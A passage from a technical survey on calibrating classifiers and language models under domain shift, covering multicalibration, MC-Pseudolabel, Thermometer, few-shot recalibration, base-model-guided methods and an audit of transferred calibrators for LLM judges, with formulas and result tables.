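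To test the selection rule, Liu trained 400 networks of the same design on each of three artificial datasets, so that they differed only through randomness in training. Average ECE on the training domains had correlations of −0.84, −0.64 and −0.70 with accuracy on the unseen domains, while validation accuracy had correlations of only 0.37, 0.37 and 0.31. None of the datasets had as many training domains as the theorem requires. The first had seven domains for four spurious features, where the theorem requires nine. Low ECE was therefore associated with higher accuracy on unseen domains even where the theorem's guarantee does not apply, at least on data built to suit the theory.

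Liu and colleagues (a different team) applied a similar rule to real images in the study of saved network versions mentioned earlier, and the benefit nearly disappeared. They ranked the most accurate versions by log loss and a class-by-class calibration error. Over 360 runs, accuracy on the unseen domain rose by an average of 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50. Over all 540 runs, including those used to develop the rule, 118 choices lowered accuracy, 76 of them by at least a point.

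The accuracy filter was essential. Without it, choosing the lowest ECE on Office-Home selected the network as it was before training in 94% of runs. That network classifies only 2.6% of images from the unseen domain correctly, but its calibration is excellent because it also gives low confidence to almost every image.

Even the small gain in probability quality disappeared after temperature scaling. In a separate comparison, with the temperature fitted only on the source domains, log loss on the unseen domains was 1.95 for versions chosen by accuracy and 1.97 for versions chosen by reliability. Averaging the weights of several saved versions worked better than choosing one. In another set of Office-Home runs, averaging gave an accuracy of 62.6%, against 61.0% for the reliability rule, and also improved all three measures of reliability.

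Liu and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can work for every new domain. If two versions of a network disagree about an image, a new domain could consist of that image alone, and its label could make either version right. Data from the known domains would look the same whichever version was right.

### Multicalibration and groups that depend on the label

A model can be calibrated at every hospital and still be badly calibrated for older women, or for patients scanned on a certain machine. Multicalibration, which began in research on algorithmic fairness and which researchers have since applied to language models' confidence, requires calibration within every group of a chosen family, where the groups may overlap. In Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, the condition is

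$$E\bigl[(Y - f(X))\,h(X) \mid f(X)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in a family } \mathcal{H}$$

If $h(x)$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this is ordinary calibration within the group. If $h$ takes other values, it acts as a weight. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains the density ratio $w(x)$ that the weighting methods discussed earlier use, a multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated in the test domain under covariate shift. Unlike a temperature fitted with weights, it doesn't have to be refitted for each new domain, provided that $\mathcal{H}$ contains that domain's ratio.

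Checking calibration within groups defined only by inputs cannot detect spurious correlations, as the two-bit example shows. The colour-following predictor gives the exact frequency of each label for every combination of shape and colour in the merged data. It is therefore calibrated in every group defined by shape and colour, but it still fails when the correlation between colour and label reverses.

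Wu and colleagues therefore allow groups that depend on the input and the label together. For each domain $e$ they use the weight

$$h_e(x,y) = \frac{p_e(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)} = \frac{P(e \mid x,y)}{P(e)}$$

where $S$ is the merged data. In the two-bit example, an image whose colour matches its label comes from domain A with probability 0.53, and one whose colour doesn't match comes from A with probability 0.33. Weighting the merged data by $h_e$ reproduces the distribution of domain $e$, so multicalibration for these weights amounts to calibration in each domain. This recovers the link to invariance that Wald and colleagues had found.

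The new theorem also covers predictors that are only approximately calibrated. If the squared calibration error is at most $\alpha$ under every weight, then in each domain no remapping of the predictor's outputs can lower its squared loss by more than $2\sqrt{\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 0.0001$, this bound is 0.02.

When groups depend only on inputs, a predictor can in principle satisfy the calibration conditions for any number of them, because the true probability of the label given the input satisfies every condition. This is not always possible when groups also depend on the label. For example, the weight $h(x,y)=y$ would require the predictor to predict each label exactly. Wu and colleagues show that for any calibrated predictor, the permissible weights are combinations of density ratios for distributions on which no remapping of its outputs would improve it. Protecting against more kinds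 of shift therefore leaves fewer predictors to choose from, and those may be less accurate on the training domains.

### The MC-Pseudolabel algorithm

To find such a predictor, Wu and colleagues repeatedly retrain a model on altered labels:

1. Train an ordinary predictor on the merged data and round its outputs to a fixed set of levels.
2. Train a second model to estimate $P(e \mid x,y)$, the probability that an example with this input and label comes from domain $e$.
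3. Among the examples at each output level, fit a linear regression that predicts the true label from these domain probabilities. The fitted values are the pseudolabels.
4. Retrain the predictor to reproduce the pseudolabels from the inputs alone.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the improvement that step 3 makes over the predictor's squared error stops shrinking.

If the predictor is invariant, the domain probabilities give no further information about the label among examples with the same output, so step 3 brings no improvement. A small improvement at the end therefore implies that the predictor is approximately multicalibrated. The method also has no penalty weight like CLOvE's $\lambda$ to tune.

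Wu and colleagues prove that the procedure converges for normally distributed data and a suitable family of weights, but it does not converge to an invariant predictor in every case. For example, the colour-following predictor has four output levels, one for each combination of shape and colour. Within a level the colour is fixed, so whether it matches the label depends only on the label. The regression in step 3 then reproduces the true labels exactly, so retraining returns the same predictor and the algorithm stops. The improvement in step 3 remains large, so this predictor is at least not mistaken for an invariant one. Real datasets have many different inputs at each level, which makes this failure less likely.

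The experiments cover regression tasks. In ACSIncome, models predict personal income, with occupations as domains. In PovertyMap, they predict a wealth index from satellite images of countries absent from training. The table gives the root mean squared error for ACSIncome (lower is better) and, for PovertyMap, the correlation between the predicted and true index in urban or rural areas, whichever is worse (higher is better). For the first three rows, the team chose all settings without data from the test domain.

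| Method | ACSIncome error | PovertyMap correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.487 ± 0.009 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| CLOvE | 0.455 ± 0.005 | 0.46 ± 0.09 |
| MC-Pseudolabel | 0.428 ± 0.009 | 0.50 ± 0.07 |
| Training on the test domain | 0.332 ± 0.001 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |

On ACSIncome, the new method closes 38% of the gap between ordinary training and training on the test domain. On PovertyMap, the differences between the first three rows are well within the noise. CLOvE reaches 0.51 on PovertyMap if its settings are chosen using data from countries used for neither training nor testing, which suggests that the strength of its penalty is hard to set from the training countries alone. A third dataset, on a ship's power use, has no domain labels, so Wu and colleagues built the groups from examples with large errors. The error fell from 1.92 to 1.61, while the best competing methods reached 1.69,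 with standard errors of about 0.2.

These results measure prediction error and correlation, so they do not show how reliable the stated probabilities are in a new domain. The algorithm has no version for classification yet.

### Beyond mixtures of the known domains

Calibration on the training domains carries over with certainty to their mixtures. Suppose a new domain draws a share $\alpha_k$ of its cases from known domain $k$, and let $q_k(v)$ be the fraction of that domain's cases to which the predictor gives the output $v$. The frequency of positives among all cases with output $v$ is

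$$\frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, q_k(v)\, v}{\sum_k \alpha_k\, q_k(v)} = v,$$

whatever the shares are. A merger of two known hospitals would cause no trouble. The bound for MD-TS is also tightest for such mixtures.

Anything further requires an assumption about how domains can differ. Kamath and colleagues consider families of domains described by a parameter, such as the reliability of colour. If the distribution merely changes continuously with the parameter, a predictor can be invariant over infinitely many training domains and still fail on others in the family, because the distribution may change differently outside the training range. If the distribution is an analytic function of the parameter, its behaviour on a small range determines it everywhere. In that case, when the sets of inputs and labels are finite, invariance over almost any two training domains implies invariance over the whole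 family. The two-bit domains meet this condition as long as only colour's reliability varies. If shape's reliability changes too, so that shape is right 60% of the time, the shape-only predictor's confidence is still 0.75.

A flexible network can also pass the calibration test while still relying on the spurious feature. Suppose the digits in domains A and B have different backgrounds. A network could then predict from colour in both domains, with confidence 0.9 on one background and 0.8 on the other. It would be perfectly calibrated in A and in B, and it would satisfy the definition of invariance because neither confidence value occurs in both domains. But in the unseen domain it would be right only 10% of the time. MD-TS corrects confidence in much the same way, by using features that distinguish the domains. Calibration on every known domain is therefore stronger evidence that a model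 ignores spurious features when the model is simple or the domains look alike than when the model is a large network that can tell one hospital's scans from another's.

Even a predictor with no spurious features can lose its calibration if the label becomes rarer. The theorem for classifiers assumes that positives are equally common in all domains, which was not true of the chest X-rays discussed earlier. For example, suppose a test gives the correct result for 75% of sick patients and 75% of healthy ones at every hospital. At a hospital where half the patients are sick, 75% of those who test positive have the disease, but at one where only a tenth are sick, that figure falls to 25%.

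## Language models: inferring a new task's calibration from unlabelled prompts

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions is a classifier. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" serve as its confidence in the four options. Here the domains are tasks or topics, such as abstract algebra, virology or fact-checking. The same model handles all of them, and users keep bringing new tasks for which nobody has collected correct answers.

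Calibration errors differ between topics much as they do between hospitals. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) merged five subjects from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and found a combined ECE of only 2%. Each subject on its own had a higher ECE, and in virology it was 3.5 times as high. Some of the difference is noise from subjects with few questions, but the team found the same pattern in a larger dataset.

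A temperature fitted on one task is therefore of limited use on another. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that such a temperature typically fails to improve calibration on other data. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits a new temperature for every dataset and describes recalibration as necessary. Fitting each temperature requires labelled answers, but unlabelled prompts are available as soon as people start using the model. Two methods from 2024 infer the correction from those prompts, so they are forms of unsupervised domain adaptation.

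### Thermometer: one hidden temperature per task

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each task $k$ has its own unknown temperature $\tau_k$, and trains a small "recognition network" to infer it from prompts without answers. The network takes $\phi(x)$, the language model's last-layer features for prompt $x$, and outputs a positive number $\psi_\theta(\phi(x))$, which estimates the task's temperature from that prompt alone.

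To combine the estimates, the team treats each one as a bell curve with variance $\epsilon = 0.01$ centred on the network's output. Multiplying the curves for $N_k$ prompts gives a narrower one:

$$q(\tau_k) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\tau_k \;\Big|\; \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{n=1}^{N_k}\psi_\theta(\phi(x_n^k)),\; \frac{\epsilon}{N_k}\right)$$

For MMLU's professional law questions, $N_k$ is 1,533 and the standard deviation is only 0.0026, so the team ignores it and uses the average $\hat\tau_k$ as the task's temperature. The standard deviation shrinks as prompts are added even if all the estimates are off in the same direction, so the temperature could be wrong by more than 0.0026.

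Training maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N_k}\log p(y_n^k \mid x_n^k, \hat\tau_k) + \lambda \log p_0(\hat\tau_k)\right]$$

The first term is the usual log loss with its sign reversed, so it needs labelled answers from the training tasks. The second keeps temperatures away from zero and from very large values. Its prior $p_0$ is a gamma distribution that peaks at 1, and its weight $\lambda$ is 0.01. (One displayed formula in the paper puts a minus sign before the prior, which would reward unlikely temperatures. The pseudocode has the right sign.)

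The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a training task at random and draw 128 labelled prompts from it.
2. Run the recognition network on each prompt's features and average the outputs.
3. Divide the logits of all 128 prompts by that average and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the recognition network to lower the loss, then return to step 1.
5. For a new task, average the network's outputs over unlabelled prompts and use the result for every question in the task.

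Unlike MD-TS, Thermometer is not trained to reproduce temperatures fitted beforehand, so training penalizes a wrong temperature only to the extent that it makes the probabilities worse. Thermometer also uses a softplus function to keep the temperature positive, which MD-TS does not guarantee.

### Leaving one task out

For multiple-choice questions, Shen and colleagues trained on all but one of a benchmark's tasks, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every task. They used MMLU and 23 datasets from BIG-bench, a more varied collection that includes arithmetic, film dialogue and handwritten digits drawn with text characters. For free-form answers they used MRQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with six datasets for training and six others for testing. Their main model was Llama-2-Chat 7B, and their second was FLAN-T5-XL, an older design with three billion parameters.

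The comparison includes the right baseline, a pooled temperature fitted on the same training tasks. The table gives average ECE in percent.

| Model and benchmark | No calibration | Pooled temperature | Thermometer | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, MMLU | 26.0 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2-Chat, BIG-bench | 23.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat, MRQA | 12.7 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
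| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 18.1 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 19.2 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 4.3 |

On MMLU with Llama-2-Chat, Thermometer improves calibration on all 57 subjects. Using one pooled temperature accounts for 77% of the average gain. Choosing a temperature for each subject accounts for the rest and closes 72% of the gap between the pooled temperature and the oracle. The pattern is nearly the same for log loss, which is 1.253 for the pooled temperature, 1.220 for Thermometer and 1.205 for the oracle, so the gain doesn't depend on how ECE bins predictions.

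Thermometer does slightly worse than the pooled temperature on BIG-bench with Llama-2-Chat, though the difference is well within the noise. Shen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the variety of the tasks, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Thermometer beats the pooled temperature on 20 of the same 23 tasks with FLAN-T5-XL. The pooled temperature leaves a larger error for FLAN-T5-XL than for Llama-2-Chat (12.1% against 8.7%), so there was more for a task-specific temperature to correct.

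The method has a lower ECE than the pooled temperature on four of six MRQA datasets, but this gain is also within the noise. The confidence it calibrates there is less direct, because it belongs to the model's choice of "yes" or "no" when asked whether the answer it has just written is correct. An answer counted as correct if it shared even one word with the reference answer, so a calibrated confidence of 90% refers to a lenient standard of correctness.

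### How many tasks and how many prompts

Thermometer's calibration depends a good deal on the number of training tasks. When it was trained on 5, 10, 25 or 56 MMLU subjects, ECE on the remaining subject fell sharply between 5 and 10 and more slowly after that. For MD-TS, four domains were enough on the microscope images. The form of the network also matters more for Thermometer than the choice of regression did for MD-TS, where it made little difference. A linear version of Thermometer had an ECE of 10.2% on MMLU, which is closer to the pooled temperature's 11.9% than to the full network's 7.8%.

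The number of unlabelled prompts hardly affects calibration. ECE on MMLU was 8.1% with a temperature estimated from one prompt, 7.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 128, with intervals of about 0.8 points either way. One question from a subject is apparently enough to estimate roughly what temperature the subject needs. The method therefore depends less on data collected in advance than its design suggests, because the first question a user asks can supply the features. Giving every question its own temperature did only slightly worse than averaging.

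With about thirty or more labelled answers from the new task, fitting a temperature directly on them works better than this method. The threshold was about as low for the blood-cell images.

A Thermometer trained on one model can also calibrate larger models of the same family. The one trained on Llama-2-Chat 7B improved calibration for the 13B and 70B versions. Running Thermometer adds about 0.5% to the time needed to answer a question.

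### Few-shot recalibration: twenty questions and a curve

Li and colleagues' method is designed for slices, which are mixtures of domains in any proportion. For example, the questions in one user's session might be 80% biology and 20% history. A second language model, the recalibrator, takes 20 unlabelled questions from a slice and predicts the first model's precision at ten confidence thresholds (0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0). Precision at a threshold $c$ is the share of correct answers among those given with confidence above $c$. The ten predicted values are joined by straight lines to form a curve of precision against threshold.

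The recalibrator needs many examples of slices with known curves, and the team made them from labelled domains:

1. Draw the number of domains $m$ at random, with an average of five.
2. Choose $m$ domains and random weights that add up to 1.
3. Draw labelled questions from this mixture, run the first model on them, and compute its precision curve.
4. Keep 20 of the questions without their answers as the input, and use the curve as the target.

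This turned the 57 subjects of MMLU into 20,000 training slices. The mixing looks like a cure for the shortage of targets in MD-TS, but it is only a partial one. If domain $k$ makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of a slice, and a fraction $s_k(c)$ of its answers have confidence above $c$, the precision of the slice is

$$\text{prec}(c) = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, s_k(c)\, \text{prec}_k(c)}{\sum_k \alpha_k\, s_k(c)}$$

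This is a weighted average of the domains' precisions, so it never falls outside their range. The synthetic slices contain new combinations of known errors, but none represents a domain on which the model does worse than on every known domain.

A further calculation turns the curve into corrected confidences. Suppose 60 of the model's answers have confidence above 0.6, with a predicted precision of 0.80, so 48 of them should be right. Of those 60, 40 have confidence above 0.8, with a predicted precision of 0.90, so 36 should be right. The other 20, with confidence between 0.6 and 0.8, should then include 12 correct answers, so each gets a new confidence of 12/20, or 0.60.

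Subtraction magnifies errors in the recalibrator's predictions. If the recalibrator predicts 0.75 instead of 0.80 at the lower threshold, the estimated number of correct answers in the middle group drops to 9 of 20, or 0.45. A 5-point error in the curve becomes a 15-point error in the confidence.

The training loss also deliberately pushes the curve downwards. It penalizes overestimates of precision five times as heavily as equally large underestimates, because overestimates let wrong answers through. If the true precision is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9, the best prediction under this loss is about 0.82 rather than the mean, 0.85. This bias helps when choosing a safe threshold, but an unbiased estimate would be better for calibration.

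### New mixtures and unseen domains

Li and colleagues tested the method on two large language models from 2023, PaLM2-Large and LLaMA-65B, using a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as the recalibrator. Besides MMLU, they used XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. XNLI covers ten genres in each of fifteen languages, for a total of 150 domains. The table gives the average ECE over 2,000 test slices, in percent.

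| Method | MMLU, PaLM2-Large | MMLU, LLaMA-65B | XNLI, PaLM2-Large | XNLI, unseen domains, PaLM2-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 6.3 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Temperature from the slice's 20 questions, with labels | 7.9 | 12.0 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Pooled temperature | 6.3 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Pooled precision curve | 8.2 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Few-shot recalibration | 5.3 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
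| True precision curve | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The MMLU slices are new mixtures of subjects that were all in the training data, so those two columns measure how well the recalibrator recognises known subjects. Only the last column tests new domains, which are ten combinations of genre and language held out of training. Even these were not very different from the training data, because each genre comes in fifteen languages, so at least five languages per genre remained in training, and XNLI has the same sentences translated into each language.

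On the unseen domains, few-shot recalibration beats the pooled temperature by 1.2 points. A single precision curve, computed from the merged training data and applied to every slice, already gains 0.9 points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on recognising the domain. Few-shot recalibration has a lower ECE than this pooled curve on only 55% of slices. The pooled curve is the fairer baseline because few-shot recalibration also outputs curves. On MMLU, the pooled curve does worse than the pooled temperature, so the gain there must come from adapting to the slice.

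The pooled temperature is also weaker than it could be. The team chose it to minimise ECE on the merged training data, where errors in different domains can cancel. Minimising log loss might have given a different value. The low errors in the last row aren't comparable with those from an oracle temperature, because a curve computed from a slice's own answers can correct each confidence level separately.

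Li and colleagues also used the curves to choose thresholds. With PaLM2-Large on MMLU and a target of 90% precision, few-shot recalibration met the target on 85% of slices, compared with 78% for an average of the 57 subjects' curves and 64% for the pooled curve. Most of the gain over the pooled curve comes from the deliberately pessimistic loss. With a symmetric loss, the method met the target on only 68% of slices, fewer than the averaged curve did. Reducing the number of questions from 20 to 5 had a smaller effect, lowering the success rate to 81%.

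The method did clearly worse than the average curve on a smaller model, LLaMA-30B. With a target of 95% precision, it succeeded on 52% of slices and the average curve on 94%, although the average curve's threshold was one that few answers passed. The team attributes the method's result to the model rarely reaching 95% precision on any slice, which left the recalibrator few examples to learn from.

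### One temperature or ten points on a curve

A single temperature cannot correct a model that is overconfident when it reports 0.9 and underconfident when it reports 0.5, but a curve can. However, the recalibrator then has to predict ten numbers instead of one. It also requires a count of the answers at each confidence level. Because 20 questions give only a rough count, in practice the language model has to answer a larger unlabelled batch first.

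Thermometer needs the model's internal features, which companies that sell access to models rarely expose. Few-shot recalibration needs only the text of the questions and the model's confidence in each answer, but it requires fine-tuning a second language model with seven billion parameters.

Both methods assume that similar-looking questions need the same correction. They would fail on a new set of law questions that resembles the old one but contains more trick questions. The term $\lambda$ in the MD-TS bound represents this problem.

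### Newer models: the base model in place of labelled tasks

No published work appears to re-test either method on a newer model. The three later papers below cite Thermometer but do not run it. Two of them replace the labelled training tasks with information from the base model.

A chat model starts as a base model, which developers train to predict text and then adjust so that it follows instructions. The adjustment tends to make it overconfident, while the base model is often well calibrated. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit the chat model's temperature so that its probabilities match those of the base model on unlabelled questions from the new task. They call the method disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), because it uses only questions on which both models choose the same answer:

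$$\hat\tau = \arg\min_{\tau>0} \sum_{x:\ \hat y_{\text{base}}(x) = \hat y_{\text{chat}}(x)} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}(x;\tau)\bigr)$$

A two-option example shows why disagreements cause trouble. Suppose the chat model prefers A with a logit gap of 3, a confidence of 0.95. If the base model gives A a probability of 0.8, a temperature of 2.16 makes the two agree. If the base model gives A only 0.4, no temperature can lower the chat model's confidence in A below 0.5, so the best fit is an infinite temperature. A few such questions would leave the chat model badly underconfident.

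The team fitted a temperature for each MMLU subject. The table gives average ECE over the 57 subjects, in percent.

| Model | No calibration | DACA | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

DACA beats the labelled temperature for three of the four models. That temperature comes from a small validation set for each subject, so it is not necessarily the best possible one. The paper doesn't test a pooled temperature, and pooling produced most of the gain for Llama-2-Chat, so the results don't show how much these newer models benefit from separate temperatures. DACA can also use a base model other than the chat model's own. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, it reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

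*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the confidence directly from the base model instead of using a temperature. The chat model writes an answer, the base model assigns a probability to each of its tokens, and the average of these probabilities is the confidence. To save compute, a second version trains a linear map from the chat model's internal features to the base model's, so that the base model needn't run on every question. On MMLU, the first version had an ECE of 3.8% to 4.7% for three chat models, compared with 4.7% to 7.0% for DACA.

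The labelled baseline on MMLU is hard to believe for two of the models. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE was 25.7% without calibration, 22.6% with a temperature fitted on labels and 7.0% with DACA. DACA also fits a single temperature, so a temperature fitted well on labels should have come close to 7.0%.

The base model is a weaker guide on free-form questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the lower-compute version had an ECE of 3.9% on one set of trivia questions but 31.3% on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Its average ECE stays at about 20% when the map is trained on one of four datasets and tested on another. Tan and colleagues stress this stability and contrast it with a temperature fitted on labelled data, whose ECE rises by 8.9 points on a new dataset. But the temperature averages only 6.3% on its own datasets, so its ECE after the move is still lower, at roughly 15% to 18% depending on how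 the team averaged.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates models that reason at length before answering, using agreement between several sampled answers in place of labels. The method assumes that the unlabelled questions come from the same distribution as the test questions.

### When the prompt contains a few labelled examples

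Prompts often include a few solved examples to show a model what to do. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) uses those examples as a tiny validation set, so its calibrator, CalibFormer, needs labels from the new task, but only the ones already in the prompt. The paper leaves Thermometer out of its comparison because Thermometer depends on one model's internal features and is ambiguous for labels longer than one token.

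The language model predicts the label of each example from the examples before it. At each step, a small network receives the model's two highest probabilities, whether the previous prediction was right, and the probability the model had given to the true label. From these inputs, it estimates the probability that the model's answer to the actual question is right. The network was trained once, on three language models and ten tasks, and tested on eight other tasks and four other models.

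With randomly chosen examples, average ECE fell from 12.2% to 4.5% for Gemini-2.5-Flash on the four tasks tested, and from 25.7% to 7.2% for Phi-4-mini on all eight. The best temperature fitted to the same few examples gave 6.7% and 9.1%, respectively. The method sometimes worsens the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. For Qwen3.5-9B on one set of product reviews, with examples chosen to resemble the question, ECE rose from 4.3% to 6.3%. The comparison does not include a temperature fitted to pooled data from the ten training tasks.

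Two of the team's ablations are relevant to the earlier methods. Averaged over three models, CalibFormer's ECE was 5.4%. Training it to output a temperature instead of a confidence raised that to 7.5%, and adding a numerical representation of each question's content raised it to 8.5%. Thermometer and few-shot recalibration use only the questions' content. Dhar and colleagues attribute the higher ECE from adding content to memorising the training domains, which is easier with ten tasks than with the 56 subjects that Thermometer had on MMLU. When they scrambled the representation during training, so that it showed only which questions in a prompt resembled each other, ECE fell to 5.7%.

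## Language models: when a calibrator fitted in one domain is moved to another

Developers often fit a calibrator on one task and reuse it on another without collecting any prompts from the new task, even unlabelled ones. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well this works, using confidence estimates based on a model's stated scores, token probabilities, wording or reasoning.

### An audit of language-model judges

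*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* studies judges, language models that grade other models' answers. The judge reads a question, a reference answer and a small model's answer, then outputs a number from 0 to 1, which the study treats as the probability that the small model's answer is right. The study uses 40 questions from each of eight domains, including arithmetic, reading comprehension, summaries and computer code.

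For every ordered pair of domains, the team fitted a calibrator on 24 questions from the first domain and tested it on 24 from the second. This produced 448 transfers with eight small judges. Adding five more judges and a second set of answers brought the total to 1,176.

The team compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression and Platt scaling, which changes a score $s$ to

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b)}}, \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

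Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. The table covers the 448 main transfers. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement over the judge's own scores.

| Calibrator | Labels used | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, one other domain | 24 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, one other domain | 24 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, one other domain | 24 | −0.078 | 33% |
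| Pooled temperature, seven other domains | 168 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature, target domain | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, target domain | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |

Pooling data from seven domains improved calibration only slightly over a temperature fitted on one domain, and sixteen labels from the target domain worked at least as well as 168 labels from other domains.

Most of this improvement could have come from temperatures so high that they moved every confidence close to 0.5, whatever the judge's score. The judges' own scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, in the halved form for yes-or-no tasks. The pooled temperature lowered this to 0.251 and the target-domain temperature to 0.243, but answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25.

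Platt scaling can also shift all scores up or down through $b$, by an amount that depends on the accuracy in the source domain. In a fifth of the fits, the slope $a$ fell below 0.01, so the calibrator gave nearly every answer the same confidence, close to the source accuracy. If 90% of answers are right in the source domain and 40% in the target domain, such a calibrator's confidence in the target domain is about 50 points too high.

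Calibrators fitted in another domain did more harm to better judge models. For four judges with seven to nine billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted in another domain made results worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge tested, it raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on sixteen labels from the target domain lowered the score by the same amount.

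Weighting the source questions to resemble the target domain did not change the Platt results. A classifier could separate the two domains' questions almost perfectly, which the team took as evidence that the domains did not overlap. But the team scored the classifier on the same forty or so questions it was fitted on, which weakens that evidence.

### Equal accuracy does not mean equal calibration

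Similar accuracy in the old and new domains is weak evidence that a calibrator will still work. In the audit, the accuracy gap between domains had a correlation of 0.25 with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second set of answers, the correlation was 0.09.

A small example shows why accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose a judge scores half of all answers 0.95 and the other half 0.6. In the source domain, 80% of the answers scored 0.95 are right, as are 40% of those scored 0.6. Platt scaling with $a \approx 0.71$ and $b \approx -0.69$ corrects both scores, changing 0.95 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4. We then apply the same calibrator to two new domains with the same mix of scores.

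| Domain | Right when $g(s) = 0.8$ | Right when $g(s) = 0.4$ | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0.71 |
| New domain 1 | 65% | 55% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| New domain 2 | 95% | 25% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.86 |

Accuracy is 60% in every domain, and so is the average confidence after scaling. But the calibrated scores are too far apart in domain 1 and too close together in domain 2. The audit uses an extreme case to prove that scores can be miscalibrated even when average confidence matches accuracy. In that case, answers scored 0.75 are right 25% of the time and answers scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time. Accuracy and average confidence are both 50%, but the calibration error is 0.5.

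AUROC does not reveal the failure either, because this calibrator, like temperature scaling, never changes the order of the answers within a domain. The judge even ranks answers better in domain 2 than in the source domain.

Decisions based on a fixed threshold change, however. When the team accepted only answers with confidence of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. The average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728, with each abstention counted as a loss of 0.5.

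### What the certificate proves

The audit also derives a test that can prove a calibrator has failed. Let $\pi$ be accuracy and $\mu$ the average calibrated confidence, with subscripts $s$ and $t$ for the source and target domains. Like ECE, the calibration error in the target domain is at least $|\pi_t - \mu_t|$. It follows that

$$\text{CE}_t \ge |\pi_t - \pi_s| - |\mu_t - \mu_s| - |\pi_s - \mu_s|$$

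If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50 while average confidence falls only from 0.80 to 0.75, the calibration error must be at least 0.25, the gap between the new confidence and the new accuracy. This lower bound can be 0 even when the calibrator is unreliable, as in the three-domain example, so a low value does not show that a calibrator is safe to use.

With a finite sample, the certificate also subtracts $4\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_t$ to allow for chance, where

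$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl(4(K+1)/\delta\bigr)}{2n}}$$

for $K$ candidate calibrators, $n$ labels in the domain and a probability $\delta$ of error. With six calibrators, $\delta = 0.05$ and sixteen labels per domain, the allowance is 2.67. No accuracy gap can exceed 1, so the certificate can't reject anything. With 1,024 labels per domain the allowance is 0.33. In simulations with that many labels, the certificate detected 13% of the calibrators whose true error exceeded 0.10.

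Much of this weakness is avoidable because the user has labels from the target domain. They could estimate $|\pi_t - \mu_t|$ directly and subtract only $2\varepsilon_t$, which is 0.11 with 1,024 labels. By the triangle inequality, this direct bound is never lower than the published one. The direct bound would still need hundreds of labels to be useful, while sixteen were enough to fit a better temperature.

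### From easy to hard mathematics and back

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) moved calibrators between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSMHard, a harder set. Llama-3.1-8B solves 82% of GSM8K and 35% of GSMHard, and Qwen3-4B solves 94% and 70%. Confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, is close to 1 for both models on both datasets.

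The table gives ECE in percent after each transfer.

| Model | Fitted on | Tested on | No calibration | Isotonic regression | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 62.2 | 41.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 16.6 | 35.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 29.8 | 26.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 6.2 | 30.4 | 5.1 |

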